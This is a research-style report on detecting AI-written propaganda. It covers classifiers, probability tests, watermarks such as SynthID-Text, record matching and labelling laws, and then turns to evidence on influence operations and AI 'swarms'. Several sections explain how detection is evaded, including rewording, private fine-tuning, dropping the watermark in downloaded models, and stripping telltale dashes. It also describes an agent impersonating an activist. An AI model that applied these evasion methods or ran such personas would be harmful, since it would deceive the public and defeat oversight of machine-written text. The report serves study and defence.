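Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2023 that software could recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk. Investigators have since exposed many influence operations, but mostly through account behaviour or model messages left in the text by mistake. Software that analyses the text itself uses one of four methods, and how well each works depends on who holds the model's weights.

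| Method | What the tester needs | Text from a hosted model | Text from a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Many examples of human and machine writing | Works if the text resembles the examples | The same, but a privately fine-tuned model may write like none of them |
| Probability test | A language model to score the text with | The tester usually has to score it with a different model | Works best if the user hasn't altered the model, since the tester can download it too |
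| Watermark | The key, or access to the host's detector | The host can mark everything it sends out | The user can leave the mark out or weaken it |
| Matching against records | The host's log of its own output | The host can search the log | There is no log |

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into groups. To build one that detects machine-written text, a developer collects texts by people and by language models, and trains the program to give the machine-written ones higher scores. The developer doesn't need help from the companies that made the language models.

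OpenAI published a classifier along with GPT-2 in 2019. It caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the classifier to be used alone. A new classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023, after ChatGPT, caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* why classifiers are hard to keep accurate. Classifiers do poorly on kinds of text missing from their training data, and they rely on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve, so developers have to keep retraining the classifiers.

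### Tests of probability

Text that a language model wrote usually looks probable to that model. A plain sentence by a person can look probable too, so a high probability proves little by itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) found a better signal in *DetectGPT*. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model calculates how probable it finds the passage.
2. A second model makes many copies of the passage, each with a few phrases replaced.
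3. The first model scores the copies, and the software calculates

d = log p(passage) − average log p(altered copies)

If the first model wrote the passage, almost any change makes it less probable, so d is large. A person chooses words without regard to the model's probabilities, so some changes make the passage more probable and others less, and d is closer to zero.

Researchers often measure detectors by their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier test of its type.

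DetectGPT needs the probabilities a model assigns to a text, which companies that host closed models seldom reveal in full. Without them, a tester has to substitute another model, which usually makes the test less accurate. Publishing a model's weights therefore makes its output easier to detect by this method, but only if users don't modify the model.

### The base-rate problem

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written. Its detector catches 90% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. It would then flag 9,000 machine-written posts and 9,900 human-written ones.

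- Of the 10,000 machine-written posts, it flags 9,000.
- Of the 990,000 human posts, it flags 9,900.

A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove more posts written by people than by machines. Even the 9,000 correctly flagged posts aren't necessarily propaganda, because many honest people use a model to tidy up or translate what they want to say.

The same detector is more useful for estimating the total amount of machine-written text. It flags 18,900 posts, or 1.89% of the total. If the platform knows the detector's error rates, it can subtract the expected false alarms and calculate the true share of 1%. This supports what Narayanan and Kapoor said about detection in bulk, but the estimate is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the detector actually flags 2% of human posts and the platform believes it flags 1%, a million posts with no machine writing would appear to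 contain about 11,000 machine-written ones.

Platforms can also judge accounts rather than single posts. If the detector's false-alarm rate is 1%, one flag in twenty posts is weak evidence of machine-written text, but five would almost never happen by chance. This reasoning assumes that the errors are independent. A person whose natural style resembles a machine's will trigger the detector repeatedly, and pooling their posts will make the platform more confident in a wrong judgment.

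### Tests on posts, rewording and other languages

Early benchmarks showed that detectors fail outside familiar conditions. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than 6 million texts from 11 models, covering 8 kinds of writing. Small deliberate alterations, different settings for how a model picks words, and unfamiliar models easily fooled the detectors. *CrisisFake* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of that period focused on fairly long English prose. Social media posts are shorter and less formal, so they give a detector less evidence.

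*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested detectors on single posts from several collections, including MultiSocial, which covers 22 languages, five platforms and seven language models, and Fox8-23, which comes from a network of more than a thousand bots that researchers found on Twitter in 2023. The table gives the AUC of Binoculars, a probability test that needs no training examples, and of two classifiers.

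| Detector | The study's own posts | MultiSocial | AIGT | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OSM-Det, built for social media | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| Classifier based on MultiSocial | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

Each classifier was close to perfect on one collection and not much better than guessing on another. The study's own best classifier also did worse on unfamiliar data, with an AUC of 0.97 on held-out posts from its own data and 0.71 on Fox8-23, a collection taken from a real bot network. All the classifiers did badly on Fox8-23. An AUC of 0.71 means that when a human post is paired with a machine-written one, the classifier rates the human post as more likely to be machine-written in nearly three pairs out of ten. Because it makes so many errors and so few posts are machine-written, a platform couldn't use such a detector to judge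 single posts.

Text from a model that nobody else has seen is even harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) acted as a fairly sophisticated propagandist and used open-weight, closed and fine-tuned models to generate 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could recognise the posts when the tester knew the models and had access to them. When the fine-tuned model stayed private, as a real propagandist's would, detection rates fell dramatically, and a study with human readers gave the same result.

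Having a model's weights can help an actor avoid detection, because they can fine-tune the model to write in a style that no detector has been trained on. Someone using a chat page gets the same style as millions of other users, and detector developers can collect as many examples of it as they like. Hosted fine-tuning can also change the style, but the provider still has the altered model and can mark or record its output.

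Rewording lowers detection rates even for familiar models. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested three commercial detectors on DeepSeek text that a rewording tool had altered. The detectors scored 81% to 84% after ordinary rewording. After rewording designed to sound human, Copyleaks scored 71%, QuillBot 58% and GPTZero 52%. The test used only 49 texts, so the ranking of the three products means little, but the drops for QuillBot and GPTZero are large. The study also found that most detectors don't accept texts below a minimum length, so they can't check many posts.

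There is less evidence on languages other than English, and it is discouraging. Dathathri and colleagues found that a classifier performed poorly in languages its underlying model hadn't been trained on. A detector trained mainly on English would therefore be a weak defence against someone like the operator in Bangladesh, who published in Bengali.

Detectors can also be unfair to people who write in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students and found that they wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. Newer detectors may do better, but a platform that uses them to look for foreign propagandists still risks wrongly accusing genuine foreign users.

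### The impossibility argument

In 2023 some researchers argued that these failures were only the beginning, because detection would become impossible as models improved. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* For any detector,

AUC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

D measures how far apart human and machine writing are. It is 0 if every text is equally likely to come from either source, and 1 if no text could come from both. If D is 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. If models learned to write exactly as people do, D would fall to 0 and no detector could do better than chance.

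The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how large D is in practice. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that D grows with the amount of text. As long as human and machine writing differ at all, a detector that does little better than chance on a single post may reliably classify a hundred posts from the same source.

The 2026 results suggest that single posts haven't reached the limit either. By this formula, an AUC of 0.97 is possible only if D is at least 0.75, so the posts in that collection differed greatly from human ones. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers assembled the data, a problem that *CrisisFake* also investigates. Still, the main difficulty now seems to be that text from each model and platform differs from human writing in its own way, so a detector that has learned one set of differences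 misses others.

Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that repeatedly rewording text with another model could defeat several kinds of detector. This finding has held up better than the prediction that reliable detection would be impossible.

### How a watermark works

A company that hosts a model doesn't have to wait for differences to appear, because it can add one. A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice and software can find. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known method. It leaves the model alone and changes only how the software picks each token:

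1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text.
2. The software turns the previous token into a number and uses that number to start a random number generator.
3. The generator divides the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The favoured share is γ, often one half. The division looks random, but anyone who knows the rule can repeat it.
4. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every favoured token.
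5. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of picking a favoured token by e², or about 7.4. If the favoured tokens had a combined probability of 50% without the bonus, they have 88% with it. But the bonus changes little where one token is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a 99% probability after "Barack", its probability stays above 90% even when every alternative is favoured and it isn't. This protects the quality of the text, but it also leaves predictable text with hardly any watermark.

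To test a text, the detector repeats the division for each token and counts the favoured ones. It doesn't need the model. A person who knows nothing of the rule will use favoured tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the detector measures how far the count is above chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of favoured tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens over the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall.

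With γ = 0.5, an ordinary text of 200 tokens, or about 140 English words, contains 100 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which ordinary text should pass only about 3 times in 100,000, so the detector reports a watermark. If someone then rewords the text and 110 favoured tokens are left, z falls to about 1.4. Roughly one ordinary text in thirteen would score that high, so the score is no longer strong evidence of a watermark.

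The watermark is usually stronger than in this example. In tests on a small open-weight model with a bonus of 2, texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, which gives a z of about 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of roughly 500 such texts and flagged none of the human-written ones. Most of the texts it missed were very predictable, such as near-copies of passages the model had memorised.

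The low false-alarm rate nearly solves the base-rate problem. At 3 in 100,000, the 990,000 human posts in the earlier example would produce about 30 false alarms instead of 9,900. The real rate may be somewhat higher. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-test produces more false alarms in practice than theory predicts. Repeated phrases can also cause false alarms, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. Even a rate ten times as high would produce only about 300 false alarms.

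Short posts are harder to detect. A 40-word post has about 57 tokens, and at the watermark strength used in those tests, about 45 of them would be favoured. This gives a z of about 4.5, which is barely over the threshold, so a fair number of such posts would fall below it.

### Rewording a watermarked text

Changing a few words doesn't remove the watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate the worst case for a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them favoured. Someone who knows the rule changes 200 tokens, and each change makes both that token and the next one unfavoured, because each token determines which tokens are favoured next. The remaining 600 favoured tokens still give a z-score of 6.3.

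Thorough rewording is more effective, but a weak signal can add up over many texts. If rewording leaves 55% of the tokens favoured, as in the example above, the formula reduces to z = 0.1 × √T, which reaches 4 at 1,600 tokens, or about 28 short posts. A platform could therefore still catch an account by pooling its posts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up study, found that detectors needed about 800 tokens on average after people heavily reworded the text.

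Rewording a watermarked text with a model that has no watermark may remove most of the watermark, because the second model chooses its own tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that this would make the writing worse, since they assumed that public models were much weaker than the watermarked one. They added that a person with an equally good model "could generate their own text" and would have no reason to use the watermarked one.

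That was a reasonable assumption in January 2023, a month before the LLaMA leak. It no longer holds for propaganda, because small open-weight models write acceptable posts and news stories. A propagandist who worries about watermarks can use one of those models. A watermark is therefore most likely to catch people who paste text straight from a chat page because they don't know about it or don't care. Many amateurs probably do this, and so do some professionals, judging by how careless the operators in the providers' reports were.

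### SynthID-Text

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots. According to Dathathri and colleagues, this was the first use of a text watermark on a large scale. It also works by changing how the software picks tokens, but it holds a knockout tournament instead of adding a bonus:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a series of marks, each 0 or 1, one for every round of the tournament.
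3. It draws candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round the token with the higher first mark wins, in the next round the second mark decides, and so on. The software breaks ties at random.
5. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

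When two different tokens compete, the winner has a mark of 1 three times out of four, because its mark is 0 only if both tokens have a mark of 0. In ordinary text, a token has a mark of 1 only half the time. The detector recalculates the marks for a suspect text and averages them, and a high average indicates the watermark. If the next word is almost certain, the candidates are usually all the same token and the tournament has no effect, so this watermark is also weak on predictable text.

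With two tokens in each match, the method doesn't change the model's probabilities on average, because the marks are random and, over many seeds, raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. Google's standard version of SynthID-Text uses two tokens per match, usually with 30 rounds. Using more tokens in each match makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

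Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on live users. It sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model but were well within what chance would produce. In a smaller test, people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no clear preference. The watermark slowed one model by 0.57%.

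The live test is strong evidence that a host can watermark text without annoying its customers, but it didn't measure whether the watermark catches propagandists. SynthID-Text worked about equally well in different languages, which is an advantage over classifiers. But Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that rewording the text with another model weakens the watermark, that companies have to cooperate for watermarks to cover most hosted text, and that watermarks are hard to enforce on open models.

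Companies haven't always wanted to help with detection. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark and had debated for about two years whether to release it. In a survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. This is the same collective action problem that Goldstein and colleagues described for vetting customers.

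### Matching text against a provider's records

A host can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for a match to a suspicious text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, rewording cut the detection rate of the detector DetectGPT from 70.3% to 4.6%. A search of 15 million stored texts for passages with a similar meaning still found 80% to 97% of the reworded texts.

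The host's records can also connect a text to the account that requested it, whereas a classifier or an ordinary watermark can show at most that a machine wrote it. The records can reveal what else the customer requested, including whether they ordered dozens of other posts, which is the evidence investigators need.

Each company can search only the records of the models it hosts, so covering most hosted text would require many companies to search their records on request. Dathathri and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, since the company has to store all its customers' conversations. Short posts would also produce false matches, since thousands of people may independently write much the same sentence about electricity prices.

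### Watermarks built into the weights

A host can enforce a watermark because it controls the step in which software picks the next token, and the customer receives only the finished text. Someone who downloads the weights runs that step on their own machine and can use software that leaves the watermark out. Tse and colleagues conclude that no one can enforce reliable labelling once a model is openly released, which makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise and trace disinformation.

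Researchers have tried to put the watermark into the model's weights, so that the model favours certain tokens whatever software runs it. One approach is to train the model to imitate watermarked text. Another is to change the final layer directly, but *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that this change can be easy to find and remove.

The pattern also has to survive the changes that users make to a model for ordinary reasons. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested existing watermarking methods against fine-tuning, merging two models, and quantization (rounding the weights to save memory), and found that none was durable.

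Later methods do better. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a watermark that is nearly as detectable as one that a host adds, and very robust to both text edits and changes in the weights. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that its watermark stayed easy to detect after the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits each.

Fine-tuning remains a serious problem for watermark detection. The detector described in *OpenMarkX* caught 70% of watermarked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500 steps, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best earlier methods in the comparison caught 48% and 23%. In the example of a million posts, a detector with a 37% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 3,700 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones.

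A watermark built into a model's weights could still make text detectable when people download the model and use it unchanged, as most amateurs probably do. But the developer has to add the watermark before release and gains nothing by doing so. No one can add it to copies already in circulation, such as CopyCop's versions of Llama 3.

### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require marks and labels on AI-generated content by law. The main rules in the European Union, China and California differ greatly in how they treat text.

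| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Article 50 of the AI Act | Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | AI Transparency Act |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for the marking of output by older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, after a delay from 1 January |
| Machine-written text | Providers must mark it so that software can detect it; publishers must label some of it | Services must label it visibly and add hidden data to files | Not covered; the law applies to images, video and audio |

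The European rules give separate duties to the provider, who supplies an AI system, and the deployer, who uses one professionally. Providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and offer a way to detect the mark. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the details. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

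A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to comply, sets out how to mark text. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers who sign it must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. They must also offer a detector, normally for free, and make it work with other companies' detectors by 2 February 2027. Until then, a journalist with a suspicious article may have to try one company's detector after another. The code also lets providers choose whether to keep records of output, but the law firm PLMJ notes that these records alone don't meet the legal requirements.

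The 200-token threshold makes technical sense because short texts carry a weak signal. It also exempts nearly every social media post that a user requests one at a time. A reply containing fifty posts is long enough to need a watermark, but once the user publishes the posts separately, each one is close to the limit of what a detector can recognise.

The guidelines exempt grammar corrections and translations from marking, which covers much of the help that foreign propagandists want. The Iranian operators who had ChatGPT polish their English articles might legally have received unmarked text. But rewriting that changes a text's meaning needs a mark, so the slanted news stories that Claude wrote for the French agency would need one today.

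Deployers must visibly label machine-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, a quick check of spelling and grammar isn't enough. The French agency would probably have had to label its articles, and a company inside the EU could at least be fined. The rule doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, such as an unpaid individual who posts propaganda as a hobby, but someone who regularly earns money from it counts as a professional.

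These rules only partly cover open-weight models. A company that offers a chatbot built on one must mark the chatbot's output, even if the whole system is open source. A developer that publishes only the weights does not have to, because the law applies to complete systems. The Commission encourages these developers to build marking into their models anyway.

The written requirements in China, issued by its internet regulator and three other agencies, go further. A service that generates text must add a visible notice to it, and files must carry hidden data identifying the service. Social media platforms must check for this data and label posts that contain it, and they must label a post as suspected AI output if they find other signs. Users must declare machine-written material when they publish it, and the rules forbid removing the labels. A service may leave out the visible notice if a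 customer asks, but it must then keep a record for at least six months. Copying and pasting text leaves the file's hidden data behind, so for ordinary posts the system depends mostly on the visible notice and users' honesty.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required marks, but this rule doesn't affect models that write only text.

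An older Californian law, in force since July 2019, does cover text. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or sell something. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated. A person who asks a chatbot for twenty political posts and publishes them by hand isn't running a bot under that definition.

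## Whether more text brings more influence

A person who generates political posts with a chatbot still needs people to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that finding readers is much harder than writing, so making text easier to produce changes little. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a propagandist uses a chat page, an API or downloaded weights, because none of these supplies an audience.

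A rough formula separates the parts of their claim:

influence = number of posts × people reached per post × effect on each person

An actor can use a language model to increase the number of posts at little cost, but total influence rises only if the other two numbers do not fall. An account with 300 followers that posts ten times a day mostly reaches the same 300 people ten times, and the platform is more likely to notice it.

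Before language models, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people at its height, producing almost 1,000 items a week for 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A laptop running a small model could write 1,000 short posts in an hour or two. But the agency's figures come to only two or three items per employee per week, so either the count is incomplete or the staff spent most of their time on other work, such as running the accounts. The agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still disagree about how it affected them.

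### DCWeekly before and after GPT-3

The best evidence of how a model changes a real influence operation comes from DCWeekly, an early site of the Russian network CopyCop. The site posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day contained a stray note naming the model.

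Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They had downloaded the site's archive before the BBC exposed the operation that December.

With the model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months without it. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Faster writing can't be the whole explanation, because copying an article takes hardly any writing. The operators also used the model to score possible stories for importance, which probably sped up the choice of what to publish. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time.

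**Range of topics.** Software sorted the vocabulary of the articles into 28 topics and estimated what share of each article belonged to each topic. The researchers then calculated every article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread over the topics:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of the article, and so on. An article on a single topic scores 0. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose for every other number of topics tested, from 4 to 48. However, this average measures how much each article mixes topics, so a site that covered fifty subjects, one per article, would still score 0.

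In a second test, a language model scored what each article was about, and the scores showed a clear change of subject between June and October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel that October, but the gun and crime scores still rose after the researchers allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted a broader site that looked more like a real newspaper, or the change may have been a side effect of their use of a language model.

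The researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the website's credibility, both from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

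DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles, and the effect on each reader stayed about the same. The study did not measure how many people read each article, and its survey participants read the articles because researchers asked them to. DCWeekly's influence therefore grew 2.4-fold only if the average article had as many readers as before.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

Most of DCWeekly's articles were probably there to make the site look real. The operators also used the site to launch more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated it.

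Two of the DCWeekly researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, have since measured how far such stories spread. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview about the results. The study followed 11 stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance from Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the yacht story. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before Storm-1516 claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. The researchers could therefore count posts on X that contained both names and compare them with all posts about Zelenskyy. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of posts about him, on average.

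Eleven stories in a year and a half accounted for a noticeable share of a worldwide conversation, while thousands of rewritten news articles served as background. Storm-1516 spread its stories through influencers who already had followers. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though the 8% may overstate the campaign's reach. A word count includes posts that mock or debunk a story, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which have probably spread further than most.

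The count also doesn't measure whether people believe the stories. Linvill argues that this may not matter, because politicians who see people discussing a subject may conclude that the public cares about it. Some politicians also spread the stories themselves. Vice President JD Vance repeated a story invented by Storm-1516, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

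### One prompt, six accounts

An accidental experiment in OpenAI's February 2026 report isolates the effect of the audience. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts that wrote material for Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. It named the operation Fish Food. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts.

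| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| The account's followers | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 |

The same model wrote both tweets in response to the same prompt, yet one got more than 2,600 times as many views as the other. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were a more likely explanation than anything in the AI-generated text. The larger account also got more views per follower, perhaps because other people shared its tweet or X recommended it more widely.

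The sample was only six tweets, which differed in wording and were not randomly assigned to accounts, and there were no human-written tweets for comparison. But the gap is so large that wording probably explains little of it. An amateur's account is more likely to resemble the one with 827 followers, even if the amateur has a better model.

The same user asked ChatGPT to edit plans for interference campaigns in Africa that included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious plan had an annual budget of up to $600,000. A hosted model can write several thousand articles for a few hundred dollars, so text would have been a negligible part of the cost.

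### How far the operations of 2026 spread

OpenAI and Anthropic rate most of the influence operations they expose on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six. The table gives their ratings for 2026.

| Operation | Source | Category | How the material reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian sham research centre and school events | OpenAI, October | Five | Real events, unwitting staff and a reaction from a European politician |
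| Iranian articles by invented journalists | OpenAI, October | Four | About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September | Four | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets |
| No Bell: Russian articles on African politics | OpenAI, February | Four, low end | African news websites |
| Trolling Stone: defence of an alleged Russian cult leader | OpenAI, February | Four, low end | Regional news websites in Argentina |
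| Fish Food: posts for the Rybar network | OpenAI, February | Three, top end | X and Telegram accounts with large followings |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Anthropic, September | Three | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic, September | Three | About 300 fake influencer accounts |
| False news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic, September | Three | Videos on several channels and platforms |
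| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August | Three, low end | A website, social media posts and Telegram channels |
| French network of fake local news sites | Anthropic, September | Two | Its own sites and fake accounts |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic, September | Two | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site |
| People's Mojahedin operation | Anthropic, September | Two | The movement's own media and accounts |
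| Comments by the Iranian article writers | OpenAI, October | Two | Social media |
| Chinese comments on American technology and tariffs | OpenAI, June | One | Fake X accounts |
| Kenyan tweets in batches of 50 | Anthropic, September | One | Fake accounts and local influencers |

Operations that published more text did not consistently reach higher categories. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles and reached Category Two. The No Bell operation reached Category Four, though its main author, a "Dr Manuel Godsin" who doesn't appear to exist, had only 53 articles online. Every operation in the table's top two categories got its material onto a radio station, into news outlets or into real events, while those in the bottom two relied mainly on accounts and outlets they controlled.

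This pattern is partly true by definition, since an operation enters Category Four when mainstream media carry its material. The categories also don't measure audience size. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages had a few hundred followers each and its posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, yet it ranks above Fish Food, which had a tweet with 150,000 views. The line between Categories Two and Three is unclear, as the rating of the Bangladeshi videos shows.

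Independently of the ratings, Anthropic concluded that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media, including radio and global television. In its ninth case, which it did not rate, staff and contractors used Claude to write for Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik. Some of their text went out on air, and a low-resource actor has no comparable way to reach an audience.

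Small news websites are the exception. In three of the Category Four operations, the operators placed written articles with outlets that already had readers. Good writing helped them get this distribution, so access to a good model matters for this method. Some sites evidently don't check much, though. One in Ghana published a No Bell article with garbled sentences, which were left after somebody removed the dashes, apparently to hide that ChatGPT had written it.

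### Agents that find their own audience

The argument about distribution depends on the model only writing text. An AI agent, a model connected to memory, tools and social media accounts, can also help find readers. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI swarms", groups of agents that keep stable identities for long periods, adapt to how people respond and pursue a shared goal while each writes in its own voice. A 2026 paper in *Science* also warned about them. Older bots repeated themselves and were bad at conversation, and human operators were expensive. A swarm could join groups, answer strangers and build followings for months before mentioning politics.

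If that works, the audience would grow with the number of accounts, and distribution would be less of a limit. Conversation might also have a greater effect on each person, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments did.

**Simulation.** Olejnik and colleagues built a simulated social network to study such campaigns. In each of the main runs, 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 covert operators posted, replied and followed one another, all of them played by the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. A manager that never posted publicly guided the operators through a ten-stage campaign, which began with studying the population and ended with an evaluation of the results. When a civilian came across a post, a language model judged it, and the software updated the civilian's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10:

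change in opinion = persuasiveness of the post × trust in its source × discount for repetition × four other factors

The researchers ran each scenario 13 times with operators and 13 times without. With operators, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each ended 0.13 points higher, and trust in public institutions ended 0.34 points lower. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator.

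These shifts are 1% to 3% of the scale, even though there was one operator for every ten civilians and the software assessed about 50 to 60 encounters with posts per civilian. More importantly, the simulation cannot test whether reading a persuasive post from a trusted source changes a person's mind, because that assumption is built into the rule. Olejnik and colleagues say their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. Their system can be used to compare assumptions about a campaign and to rehearse defences.

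Real operations have used parts of the method. The nearest case is the People's Mojahedin operation, in which an agent running on Claude held political conversations while posing as a real activist. According to Anthropic, the operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels, sorted people inside Iran by city, age, political views and arrest record, and analysed about 52,000 messages to draw up psychological profiles of dozens of those people. But the agent used the activist's existing contacts, so it did not have to find an audience or win its trust from nothing.

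Attempts to build an audience from nothing have done worse. The Russians behind the Burke Institute had ChatGPT write replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform, and usually asked them to follow the institute's channel. The institute's official accounts still had few subscribers when OpenAI reported on them. The Malaysian platform gave its thousand accounts a warm-up period to make them look real, but Anthropic found no evidence that their activity spread into genuine communities.

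The field evidence shows that agents can run personas and hold conversations, but it does not yet show that they can gather a large audience by themselves. Some successful swarms may have gone undetected, because a swarm that worked well would look like a crowd of ordinary users. Anthropic depends on platforms and outside researchers to learn what happens to posts once they are public.

### What engagement counts miss

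DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. Views, likes and shares can't show whether they do. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can measure influence only as a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. By that standard, the 150,000 views of the Fish Food tweet are only a step towards a possible effect, because nobody knows what the viewers would have thought or done without seeing it.

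Engagement counts can be too high because operators can fake them. One request to the Malaysian platform was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The counts can also be too low because some text affects people who never see the original post.

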